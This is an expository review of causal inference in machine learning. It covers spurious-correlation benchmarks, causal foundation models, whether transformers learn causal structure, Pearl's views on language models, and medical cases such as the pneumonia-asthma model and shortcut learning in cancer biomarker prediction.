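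Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks are like this second version. Their evidence is a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models with higher accuracy in the training domain also tend to have higher accuracy in the new one. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and show that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. In the original coloured digits, for instance, the rule that is more accurate in training is less accurate in the test. The pattern is therefore a sign that a benchmark doesn't expose this reliance, though researchers often take it as reassurance that spurious correlations do little harm.

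They found the pattern in most of the datasets they audited. These datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), and the pattern would explain why standard training had been so hard to beat on them. Lynch and colleagues made a similar point about WILDS in 2023. The test images in its satellite-image task are several years newer than the training images, but nothing reverses the correlations seen in training.

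Such benchmarks can miss a network's reliance on a spurious cue. Stanford HAI describes a 2019 study in which a network learned to recognise collapsed lungs from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. The network would score well on a test set in which most patients already have tubes, but it would fail on undiagnosed patients, whom it is meant to find.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of failure even when the test data contain it. Suppose 90% of the X-rays from a new hospital preserve the shortcut and 10% break it. A network that uses the shortcut might score 95% on the first group and 40% on the second, for an average of 89.5%. A network that ignores it and scores 88% on both groups would rank lower. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method called OODSelect to search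 widely used benchmarks for such groups. They found coherent subsets of test examples on which accuracy on the line (the tendency of models that do better on the original data to also do better on new data) broke down. A search for failures will find some by chance, so it matters that the examples in a subset have something recognisable in common.

One difficulty with using the line to judge benchmarks is that the pattern depends partly on the training data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that, on a version of coloured digits, accuracy in the two domains rose together when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. Stopping training before the networks memorised the wrong labels restored the usual pattern.

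Selecting benchmarks without the pattern also guarantees that the shortcut does harm. Such benchmarks are well suited to testing whether a method can remove a shortcut, but they don't measure how often developers will encounter a harmful one. Nastl and Hardt's tasks give a better indication of that frequency, at least for tabular data, and harm was rare in them.

Methods rank differently even across benchmarks built around spurious correlations. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared published worst-group accuracies and found that methods that did better on Waterbirds tended to do worse on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied contexts. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, agreed only mildly. A developer who chose a method by its score on one of these benchmarks could easily choose one that works poorly on her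 own data.

### Where causal methods may have an advantage

Nastl and Hardt argue that supporters of causal methods must produce real datasets on which these methods succeed. The replies from 2025 only partly answer this demand. Machlanski and colleagues show an advantage for causal methods only on artificial data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues list a few datasets that meet their conditions, and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations without anyone deliberately introducing a new one. These are suitable tests, but causal methods still have to succeed on them.

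Theory gives some guidance on which datasets causal methods can help with. *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2024) divides the causal diagrams that researchers commonly assume into those where standard training already learns stable features and those where it does not. A causal method can only help with the second kind. The method also has to match the diagram. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) proves that no single independence constraint gives the best classifier on every dataset. Its method, CACM, derives the constraint from the causal diagram, and was substantially more accurate than existing methods on benchmarks where several attributes shift at once. Using the wrong constraint made accuracy significantly lower than using the right one.

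Nastl and Hardt mention promising results for causal methods under a natural shift in Terra Incognita, a dataset of wild animal photographs. They also name two medical tasks where earlier research suggests causal prediction could help: predicting deaths of hospital patients after a change in the clinical information system, and predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital. In the pneumonia task, hospital records reflect the care patients received as well as how ill they were, so a group that doctors treat intensively may look safer than it would be at home. A model that relied on this pattern could lead doctors to send those patients home, and adding more features from the same hospital would not necessarily correct the error.

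## Tests of causal inference by trained networks

Hospital records don't contain the true effect of a drug, so a network cannot learn to estimate effects by checking its answers against real data. It can learn this way from a simulated hospital, because the programmer wrote the equations and can compute the effect of any intervention. Since 2025, researchers have trained networks on large numbers of simulated causal systems, hoping the networks will learn a procedure that also works on real datasets. Others have asked whether a network can learn causal reasoning from written descriptions of experiments, as a language model might.

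### Training on simulated causal systems

Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, review networks that read a new dataset and output a causal effect without any further training. Their developers train them by repeating four steps:

1. Draw a random structural causal model from a "prior", a program that generates some kinds of causal model more often than others.
2. Run the equations to produce an observational dataset, with columns for the treatment, the outcome and other recorded variables, such as severity.
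3. Replace the treatment's equation with a constant and compute the outcomes that result.
4. Show the network only the observational dataset, ask what the intervention would do, and adjust the weights so that the true answer gets a higher probability.

In one version, the loss for a single question is

−log q(μ | x, t, D)

Here D is the observational dataset, x describes a person, and t is a treatment. The true average outcome for such people under that treatment is μ, and q is the probability density that the network's output assigns to μ. After training, the weights stay fixed. The user supplies a real dataset as one would prompt a language model, and the network outputs a distribution over possible values of μ.

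The causal assumptions enter in step 1. In the earlier example, A causing B and a hidden coin driving both produce the same data, but setting A to 1 gives an 80% probability that B = 1 in the first case and 50% in the second. If each mechanism produces half of the simulated systems, the network's best output puts half its probability on each answer. The average is 65%, which is wrong under either mechanism. If A causes B in 90% of the simulated systems, the average is 77%. If A causes B in all of them, the network will put all its probability on 80%, even for a real dataset where a hidden factor drives both variables. More rows of data would not change any of these answers.

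The first three models of this kind make different assumptions. CausalPFN trained only on systems that meet the conditions of the adjustment formula, so it assumes that the dataset records every confounder. Stith and colleagues cite a proof that CausalPFN's average estimate approaches the truth as the dataset grows if and only if the effect is identifiable among the systems in its prior. Do-PFN's prior includes systems with hidden confounders, so the network should report more uncertainty when hidden confounders are possible. CausalFM is a set of three networks, one for the adjustment formula, one for front-door diagrams and one for instrumental variables, which influence the outcome only through the treatment.

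Given the version of the hospital table with severity, a network that assumes the adjustment formula should output an effect of about plus 10 points, which is correct. If the column instead holds blood pressure at the end of the study, the numbers and the output are the same, but the true effect is minus 14. Stith and colleagues cite 2026 work on this kind of error, which proposes a way to filter out columns that the treatment may have affected. They also describe newer networks that accept partial knowledge of the causal diagram along with the data, and report that this improves the estimates considerably.

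### Accuracy when the true effect is known

Stith and colleagues compared the three models with conventional methods on data derived from a study of a job-training programme. The people's characteristics are real, but software simulates their outcomes from the recorded characteristics alone, so the true effect is known and there can be no hidden confounding. The table shows the error in the estimated average effect as a percentage of the true effect. The T-learner fits one model to people who took part and another to people who did not, then subtracts their predictions.

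| Method | 16,177 people | 2,675 people | Typical run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 115 seconds |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| T-learner | 28% | 4% | 30 minutes |
| Inverse probability weighting | 15% | 8% | not reported |

CausalPFN did about as well as the best conventional methods without any tuning, which is impressive for a network that had not been trained on data of this kind. The other two networks were barely better than a method that always estimates zero effect, which would have an error of 100%. Stith and colleagues note that both shrink their estimates towards zero, but call them competitive with two of the conventional methods, which themselves did poorly, with errors of 71% to 97%.

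CausalPFN's advantage over Do-PFN comes partly from its assumption, which is true by design in this benchmark. But the version of CausalFM in the test makes the same assumption and did worst, so a correct assumption isn't enough. The range of simulated systems also matters. Stith and colleagues cite a study in which some of these networks gave biased estimates. The study informally suggests that this happened because the networks' priors contain mostly systems with little confounding. Stith and colleagues know of no published research that compares the quality of causal priors.

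The difference in speed is real but hard to quantify from this test. The experimenters gave each component of the conventional methods 15 minutes of automatic tuning. The T-learner has two components, so tuning accounts for almost all of its half-hour run time. Less tuning time might have given similar accuracy.

### Predictors as parts of an effect estimator

A more cautious design uses a standard formula for the causal calculation and a network only for the predictions the formula needs. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2026) tested two networks in this role, TabPFN and Mitra. An earlier version of TabPFN was trained on about 130 million simulated datasets (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *TabPFN*). These also came from random structural causal models, but the network only had to predict held-out values, never the result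 of an intervention.

The formula needs predictions of a person's outcome with and without the treatment, and of the propensity score, which is the probability that such a person gets the treatment. In the hospital, the propensity score is 80% for severe patients and 20% for mild ones. Inverse probability weighting counts each treated patient 1/0.8 times if severe and 1/0.2 times if mild. The 500 treated patients then count as 1,000, of whom 200/0.8 + 90/0.2 = 700 recover, which gives the correct recovery rate of 70%. Weckstein and colleagues used "doubly robust" estimators, which combine the outcome and propensity predictions and, under standard conditions, approach the true effect if either is accurate.

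In their first set of simulations, four confounders influenced the treatment and the outcome. The analyst had the confounders themselves in the simple scenario but only distorted versions of them in the complex one. The table gives results for 1,200 people. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect.

| Source of the predictions | Simple: bias | Simple: coverage | Complex: bias | Complex: coverage |
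|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.9% | 98% | 6.0% | 93% |
| Mitra | 1.1% | 96% | 3.2% | 94% |
| Best conventional ensemble in the complex scenario | 1.2% | 95% | 12.2% | 69% |
| Linear and logistic regression | 0.9% | 96% | 30.2% | 5% |

Only the two pre-trained networks did well in both scenarios. In the complex one, a standard diagnostic would have shown no problem with the regressions, because after weighting, the treated and untreated groups looked similar on the observed variables, even though they still differed on the true confounders. In a second set of simulations, based on records of 4,802 mothers and children, TabPFN's bias averaged 0.8%, about half that of the next-best method.

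With 200 people, TabPFN nearly memorised who had received the treatment, its characteristic failure, because its input dataset included each person's own label. Memorisation undoes the adjustment because if the network gave every treated patient in the hospital a propensity score of 100%, each would count once and the weighted recovery rate would fall back to the raw 58%. The remedy is cross-fitting, in which the network predicts each person's values from a dataset that leaves that person out. In the simple scenario with 200 people, cross-fitting raised coverage from 66% to about 94%.

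Weckstein and colleagues describe their study as work in progress that has not yet been peer reviewed. All its scenarios record enough variables to adjust for confounding, but better predictions cannot correct for a confounder that was not recorded. If the hospital had not recorded severity, the estimator would give the raw difference of minus 14 points, with a 95% interval of roughly minus 20 to minus 8. Ten times as many patients would narrow the interval to about minus 16 to minus 12, which still excludes the true effect of plus 10.

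Some newer causal foundation models address this problem by reporting a range of possible effects. Stith and colleagues describe one that uses an instrumental variable to bound the effect, and another that shows how the bounds change with the strength of a possible hidden confounder. These ranges represent uncertainty better than a single number does, but a user must still judge how strong the hidden confounder could be.

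### Learning to experiment from records

Networks can learn from records of someone else's experiments, as well as from simulated systems like those above, which came with correct answers to causal questions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained a network to imitate an expert. In each episode, the expert worked with a new causal system of five variables, A to E. It first set each variable in turn and observed what changed, then used what it had found to choose the best intervention for making one variable as large as possible. The network learned only to predict the expert's actions, without acting itself.

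In every training system, D had no effect on E, direct or indirect. In the test systems, D was the main influence on E. The network could run its own experiments there, and it earned close to the maximum reward. A network that had only memorised which variables affect E would have ignored D. The trained network's choices also matched the expert's strategy more closely than any of four simpler rules did, two of which relied on correlations. Follow-up experiments showed that the network had to intervene during the test and could not rely on observation alone.

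The expert's routine of testing every variable is easy to copy, so Lampinen and colleagues made a harder version with ten variables. Only five mattered in any episode, and a cue marked them. The network quickly learned to test exactly those five, even when the cue marked a combination that had never appeared in training.

Another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues resembles the cow-and-camel problem. The rewarded object in each training scene was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards did not show which property mattered. The researchers also trained the network to predict short explanations that named one property, such as shape. When they later separated the properties, the network chose objects by the property named in its explanations. Explanations can therefore resolve an ambiguity in the training examples, as balanced data would, but whoever writes them must know which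 property matters.

Lampinen and colleagues then tried a similar task on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The model had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples covering two of the properties, and the test used the third. Chinchilla succeeded only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. They had selected the examples by how well the model did on the two familiar properties, so it might do worse with an ordinary prompt.

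### Next-token prediction of causal systems

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, removed the network's ability to experiment at test time and made the questions harder. They built every four-variable system in which each variable is a constant plus a weighted sum of the earlier variables plus noise, and each constant and weight is −1, 0 or 1. Each system has four constants and six weights, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 systems.

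They described these systems in a small artificial language. One kind of line names a system by an arbitrary four-letter code, lists up to two interventions and gives the noisy results. The other kind contains a counterfactual question and its correct answer. For example, suppose V₂ = V₁ + 1 + noise, and someone observed V₁ = 2 and V₂ = 3.1. The noise must have been 0.1, so if V₁ had been −1, V₂ would have been −1 + 1 + 0.1 = 0.1.

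Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next token of these lines. For 1,000 of the systems, the training text contained experimental results but no counterfactual questions. The transformer's answers about these systems were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 2.24 for always giving the average answer. This is close to perfect, since the text rounds numbers to one decimal place. The transformer could not have memorised these answers, so it must have combined what it learned about each system from the experiments with a method of answering learned from other systems.

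The researchers also looked for representations of the causal systems inside the network. They trained linear decoders to read each of a system's ten numbers from the network's internal signals. At the best layer for each number, accuracy on new systems ranged from 50% to 100%, compared with a third for guessing. Since the network's answers were nearly perfect, it presumably also held some of this information in a form that the decoders missed. In one demonstration, the researchers altered the internal signals until the decoder's output indicated an effect of V₁ on V₂ that the real system did not have. The network then gave the answers that would be correct if that effect existed. This is better evidence than decoding alone because it shows that the network used the signals.

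The training text included interventions labelled as such, so the result is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, which limits what one can infer from observational data. But it counts against the broader claim that a network trained by prediction can learn only associations. Butkus and Kriegeskorte call the setting a toy, and every system in it had the same simple form.

Ordinary text often mentions an effect before its cause. A network that predicts a disease from the preceding words will use any symptoms among them, just as the regression in the earlier linear example used an effect of the target. *CausalNTP* (2026) studies training samples that list a system's variables either in causal order or in some other order. Neither order was enough to make networks trained with ordinary next-token prediction rely only on direct causes, and networks trained on either order made errors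 when the order was different at the time of use. The paper proposes training the network to give the same prediction for the non-causal order as for the causal one, which seems to require the developer to know a causal order.

A test's design can also make a network appear to have causal knowledge. *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)* re-examines a network that was trained on next-step prediction and seemed to recover which variables influence which. About 60% of an apparent advantage from interventions came from a difference in sample size, and the rest disappeared when the interventions set variables to fixed values, as is standard.

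### Whether text is observational data

Large language models train by predicting text, and Pearl's 2018 argument seemed to imply that they could learn only associations. He has since changed his mind about part of it. In an interview, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), he said ChatGPT had made him reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for training text that contains causal information. He said the restrictions between the levels no longer hold "because the data is text", which can include information from the second and third levels.

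The theorem still holds, because it concerns what one can conclude from observations of the variables themselves. A network that reads "when we set A to 1, B was 1 in half the trials" observes only a sentence, but that sentence describes an intervention on A. It gives the network evidence against A causing B that no number of ordinary records of A and B could provide. Lampinen and colleagues likewise point out that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper.

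Pearl still had reservations in 2023, when he tested ChatGPT with an example from *The Book of Why*. In the example, two soldiers shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal, and Pearl asked what would have happened if one had not fired. After several prompts, ChatGPT answered correctly that the other soldier's shot would have killed the prisoner. Pearl nevertheless said that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, and that a user who moved to a problem with the same structure, such as one about inoculation, would have to start prompting from scratch. He placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths", because a system that learns by acting can predict the effects of actions it has tried, but not those of untried actions or new combinations.

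Butkus and Kriegeskorte's transformer applied one method to many systems, so training by prediction does not rule out the kind of generalisation Pearl found lacking. Their experiment does not show that ChatGPT could generalise this way. In a later interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, Pearl remained sceptical that the techniques behind language models would lead to general human-level AI. Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, conclude that these models have refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, but that it still makes sense to give AI systems an explicit engine for causal inference.

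The main objection to the argument from text is that language models may be "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements without being able to reason from them. Lampinen and colleagues quote an earlier paper in which Willig and others write that the models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data" and should not be expected to generalise. A model could answer many causal questions this way. The words "smoking causes cancer" appear in text like any others, so a network can learn to produce them from associations between words alone.

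Reciting causal claims from the training text is useful when the text is right and the question is familiar. A doctor asking about a long-established drug may not care whether the answer comes from recall or inference. But recitation fails for a new drug, or for a hospital whose patients differ from those in the published trials, which is where a developer would most want a causal estimate. Tests of language models therefore need questions whose answers are not in the training text.

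### Recalled facts and unfamiliar variables

One way to prevent a model from recalling the answer is to use variables with no meaning, such as letters. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced such a benchmark, Corr2Cause. Each question lists which variables correlate, and the model must judge whether a causal claim follows. Suppose A and B are independent, both correlate with C, and there are no other variables. If C caused both A and B, or lay on a causal path between them, A and B would normally correlate too. C must therefore be an effect of both.

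The language models of 2023 did little better on Corr2Cause than random guessing. Fine-tuning helped, but the fine-tuned models failed again when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the questions. This supported the view that language models repeat patterns from their training data without understanding them, since a model that had learned how to infer causation from correlation would not depend on variable names or phrasing.

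CLadder, a benchmark from the same year, describes the causal relations and relevant probabilities in words, and its questions cover all three of Pearl's levels. Gui and Ji's small model, Qwen2.5-3B, did no worse on CLadder questions with swapped terms than on familiar ones, even after fine-tuning on only 100 examples. Recall of real-world facts cannot explain this result. But the fine-tuning used questions from the same benchmark, so the model may have learned a procedure that works only for questions of that form.

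Recall can also interfere with inference when a prompt contradicts what the model has learned. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a direct test in which the model reads a false statement, such as that Google developed the iPhone, and then completes a sentence about who developed it. "Apple" indicates recall and "Google" indicates use of the prompt, and the researchers trace how the two answers compete inside the network. The same conflict arises when a user describes a hospital where a drug works differently than in published trials.

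These results do not show how well the largest models of 2026 reason about unfamiliar causes. Chinchilla dates from 2022 and Qwen2.5-3B is small, so newer systems may succeed where these failed. A high score on the 2023 benchmarks would also be inconclusive, because their questions have been public for three years and a new model may have seen them in training. Newly generated causal systems, like those of Lampinen and colleagues, avoid this problem, particularly if the model must choose its own experiments.

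Researchers also disagree about what role the models should have while this is uncertain. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues that they should have no part in deciding which variable causes which. Lampinen and colleagues cite a more optimistic suggestion from Kıcıman and others that the models' knowledge of real-world causes could be a starting point for causal analysis. A language model might suggest that severity influences which drug a doctor prescribes, and a separate estimator could then adjust for severity. The model could do this from recall if the relation is well documented, but an expert would still have to check the suggestion, since a confounder peculiar to one hospital may not appear in any text.

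## Medical and user evidence on trustworthy outputs

Supporters of causal modelling often say that it would make AI more trustworthy. Hutson (2021), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, a feature for Columbia University's engineering school, writes that causal reasoning can make AI more explainable, robust, fair and generalisable. These are separate claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest. At least four properties of a system's outputs matter to the people who use them, and researchers can test each one separately:

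- Accuracy that survives a change of setting. A causal model could help by picking out relationships that stay fixed, although on tabular data from different places the models with every feature usually did best.
- Sound advice about actions. A prediction of what will happen under current practice does not tell a doctor what would happen under a different treatment. That takes causal assumptions, an experiment or both.
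- Explanations that are true to what the network computed. The relevant causal model here describes the software, not the patient.
- Honest uncertainty. A causal analysis can show that the data fit several different answers, which an ordinary confidence interval does not reveal.

### The model that scored asthma as protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers at several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

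The project also tested a method that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than the others.

Invented figures show why the rule was dangerous. Suppose 11% of all patients die, but only 5% of patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, and 25% of them would die at home. A model that outputs 5% for a patient with asthma would be accurate in any hospital that treats asthma the same way. But if a hospital sent patients with asthma home because of that prediction, their risk of death would rise from 5% to 25%, and the correlation that made the prediction accurate would no longer hold.

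Recording the treatment would not necessarily solve this problem. If every patient with asthma went to intensive care, the records contain no asthma patients treated at home, so there is no recovery rate for them to use in the adjustment formula. A causal diagram would show that the records are not enough to answer the question. The 25% would have to come from medical knowledge or an experiment, and Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising care is usually unethical.

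The researchers knew of ways to repair the networks, such as deleting the asthma column or retraining without asthma patients, but they decided not to use the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, a network might treat pregnancy as protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could fix the problem by changing one weight.

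Caruana and colleagues later built a more accurate readable model from one of the project's datasets. They trained it on 9,847 patients, with 46 features each, and tested it on another 4,352. The model has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Each f_j is a curve showing how one feature changes the risk score, each f_ij does the same for a pair of features, and g converts a probability into a score. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma curve again showed a lower risk, and an expert could delete or redraw it. Deleting a finished curve is safer than deleting the column before training, because a model trained without the column could link the lower risk to a related feature, such as wheezing.

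Other curves looked suspicious too. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also get earlier or more aggressive care. Predicted risk was lower for patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a common laboratory test, probably because doctors don't order it for people who seem healthy. That pattern would disappear if a hospital tested everyone, so relying on it could make the model less accurate in a new setting, as well as making its advice less reliable.

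The causal knowledge essential in this case came from people who knew how hospitals treat asthma, not from estimating a causal effect. They looked at a readable model and saw that one of its terms was unsafe to act on.

### Cancer models that rely on correlated signs

Nobody can work out a network's rules from its weights when the input is an image, so researchers have to look for shortcuts in other ways. In 2026, Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues looked for them in networks that predict biomarkers from microscope images of tumours. Biomarkers here are molecular features, such as gene mutations, that doctors use to choose a treatment. Laboratories normally find them with molecular tests, and a network that could infer them from an image would be faster and cheaper.

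The study appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026), it covered more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) gives the number of patients as 8,221.

Many biomarkers occur together. Mutations in the BRAF gene, for example, often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. A network can therefore predict BRAF mutations by detecting MSI. Suppose 80 of 100 tumours with MSI have the mutation, as do 10 of 100 tumours without MSI. A network that predicts the mutation from MSI alone would be right about 170 of the 200 tumours, or 85%. But it would make the same prediction for every tumour within each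 group, so it could not tell which tumours in that group have the mutation.

The researchers ran this kind of test by measuring accuracy within subgroups, such as only high-grade breast cancers or only MSI-positive tumours, and found that accuracy fell substantially. Networks that predicted MSI in colorectal cancer also did worse when the researchers separated the cases by related molecular features. For certain tasks, the networks scored just over 80%, while a prediction from tumour grade alone scored about 75%. Pathologists already record grade, which rates how abnormal a tumour looks.

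This is strong evidence that headline accuracy overstates what the networks can detect. The share of the fall that comes from shortcuts is harder to determine because it depends on the causal diagram. If a mutation itself makes a tumour look more abnormal, then grade is an effect of the mutation, and holding grade fixed removes part of the mutation's visible effect. The hospital example had the same problem when the rows of the table represented blood pressure after treatment. MSI raises a similar question wherever one biomarker influences another. In either case, the subgroup test is useful for a doctor who already knows the grade and wants to learn more from the network.

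The shortcut matters because doctors may use the result to choose a drug. If MSI and BRAF mutations occurred together equally often everywhere, a network that detected MSI would keep its overall accuracy. But its errors would always fall on patients who have one without the other, and a drug chosen for a mutation the patient does not have may not work. The researchers conclude that these networks may help with screening and triage but should not replace molecular tests, and they call for models that represent biological causes explicitly. The study gives a reason to try such models, but it compared existing networks and does not show that a causal model would do better.

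Tissue images contain a second kind of shortcut, which comes from the laboratory rather than the tumour. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a review of work on one of the four cancers, calls generalisability "the central barrier" and lists differences in staining, scanners, image compression and patient populations among the causes. It describes networks that lost accuracy on data from sources they were not trained on. Bustos and colleagues trained their network to discard information about the slide and research project an image came from, but, as with the reward models above, they first had to identify these as possible sources of bias.

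### Ranking diseases by what they explain

The cases so far reveal shortcuts, but Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) tested a causal remedy in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*. Diagnostic software usually ranks diseases by their probability given the patient's symptoms and history. Richens and colleagues argue that a diagnosis should identify the disease causing the symptoms, which may not be the most probable one. They give the example of an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema, a lung disease, is common among elderly smokers but is unlikely to have caused these symptoms. Angina, which comes from poor blood supply to the heart, is a better diagnosis.

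One of their two measures is expected disablement, the number of the patient's symptoms that we would expect to disappear if somebody cured the disease:

E_dis(D) = Σ_S′ n(S′) P(S′ | evidence, do(D = absent))

The sum runs over every possible set of symptoms S′ after the cure, and n(S′) is the number of the patient's actual symptoms that are missing from S′. This is a counterfactual question, at the third of Pearl's levels.

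Suppose half of elderly smokers have emphysema, which in this example never causes chest pain. Independently of emphysema, 3% have angina, which causes chest pain 80% of the time, and other causes produce chest pain in 5% of patients. Among patients with chest pain, the probability of emphysema is still 50% and the probability of angina is 33%, so ranking by probability puts emphysema first. But curing angina would remove the pain in 31% of these patients, while curing emphysema would remove it in none, so ranking by expected disablement puts angina first.

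The calculation needs assumptions that data cannot supply. Richens and colleagues used a "noisy-OR" model, in which each disease has its own fixed chance of triggering a symptom, and the symptom appears if at least one disease triggers it. Doctors and epidemiologists set the model's structure and probabilities using medical sources and their own knowledge.

For the test, a separate panel of doctors wrote 1,671 short case descriptions, each with a known disease. Another 44 doctors each diagnosed at least 50 of the cases by listing the likely diseases, an average of 2.6 per case. The software produced lists of the same length, and a list counted as correct if it included the true disease.

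| Source of the list | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.4% |
| Software, ranking by probability | 72.5% |
| Software, ranking by counterfactual measure | 77.3% |

Both versions of the software used the same disease model, so the gain of almost 5 points came entirely from using that model to answer a causal question. This is a much cleaner comparison than most of those above, where the causal method also had different training data or a different network. The counterfactual version ranked the true disease higher in 25% of cases and lower in 2%, and the two versions tied in the rest. It helped most with rare diseases. The gain fell to 2.5 points when only the top disease on each list counted.

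The test may favour the counterfactual ranking, though. The writer of a case starts with a disease and describes the symptoms it produces, so the right answer is always the disease that explains the symptoms. A real smoker with angina may also have emphysema, and a doctor may want to know about both. The cases were also simulations, although Richens and colleagues call diagnosis a "complex real-world task". All three researchers worked for Babylon Health, a digital medicine company. In *Author Correction*, Richens, Lee and Johri (2021) corrected errors in a results table and in their statement of competing interests.

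The experiment is good evidence that a correct causal model can improve a diagnosis. But experts supplied the model, so the experiment does not show that a neural network could learn one from patient records.

### A wrong diagram and a narrow interval

Medicine can test causal estimates more rigorously by comparing them with randomised trials. An article on the news site Silicon Canals recounts a well-known failure. Analyses of the Nurses' Health Study, which followed women without assigning their treatments, linked oestrogen therapy after the menopause to a lower risk of heart disease. Randomised trials later showed the opposite, with benefits only in younger women. If healthier women were more likely to choose the therapy, for example, it would look protective even if it did harm.

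Such an error can come with a narrow confidence interval. An analyst of the hospital table who mistook blood pressure after treatment for severity would report an effect of plus 10 points, with a 95% interval of roughly plus 4 to plus 16, when the true effect is minus 14. The interval measures only how much the estimate would vary from one sample of patients to another.

Sensitivity analysis measures how far an estimate would move if an assumption were wrong. In an article in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Rohit Bhattacharya describes it as a way to examine the worst case, in which the causal graph "isn't quite correct". He considers some analysis of this kind necessary because the graph contains assumptions.

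Suppose severity is recorded correctly, but doctors also favoured wealthier patients, and nobody recorded wealth. Let γ be the number of percentage points by which wealth raises the recovery rate, and let δ be how much more common wealthy patients are among those who took the drug, within each severity group. If wealth helps equally with and without the drug, then

true effect = 10 points − γδ

The table shows the true effect, in percentage points, for several combinations.

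| Difference in the share of wealthy patients (δ) | Wealth adds 10 points | Wealth adds 20 points | Wealth adds 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | +8 | +6 | +4 |
| 40 points | +6 | +2 | −2 |
| 60 points | +4 | −2 | −8 |

The analyst still has to judge which cells are realistic, and can use the recorded confounder, severity, as a guide. The recovery rate is 40 percentage points higher for mild cases than for severe ones, and the share of severe cases is 60 points higher in the drug group. Severity therefore shifts the raw comparison by 0.4 × 60 = 24 points, from plus 10 to minus 14. A hidden factor with less than half as much influence would cancel the drug's apparent benefit. This would give a doctor good reason to want a trial before relying on the estimate.

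This analysis would not help an analyst who had mistaken blood pressure for severity, because every cell in the table is calculated on the assumption that adjusting for the row is right. Only the strength of a hidden confounder varies. Sensitivity analysis covers only the errors that somebody has thought of, so to catch this one the analyst would have to consider a second diagram and report both answers, plus 10 and minus 14.

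In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system designed to keep track of rival explanations without pursuing goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with explicit uncertainty about which of them are true. In the hospital example, it should report that the drug either helps by 10 points or harms by 14, depending on what the rows mean, rather than the average of minus 2. The records fit both theories equally well, so other knowledge would have to determine how much weight each gets. The proposal argues for a way to build safer AI but does not test whether a working system reports its uncertainty correctly.

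### True of the network or true of the world

A doctor who asks why a model gave a patient a low risk score may be asking about the model or about the patient. In the readable pneumonia model, switching asthma from "no" to "yes" lowers the score. Asthma therefore causes the lower score, but it does not lower the patient's risk. This causal explanation of the output was valuable because it exposed a dangerous model, but it would do harm if a doctor took it for a medical fact.

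Conversely, an explanation can make medical sense but be false about the network. A pathologist might explain a correct BRAF prediction by pointing to tissue that plausibly shows the effects of the mutation, when the network had responded to MSI. An explanation that sounds right to an expert is therefore weak evidence of how a network works.

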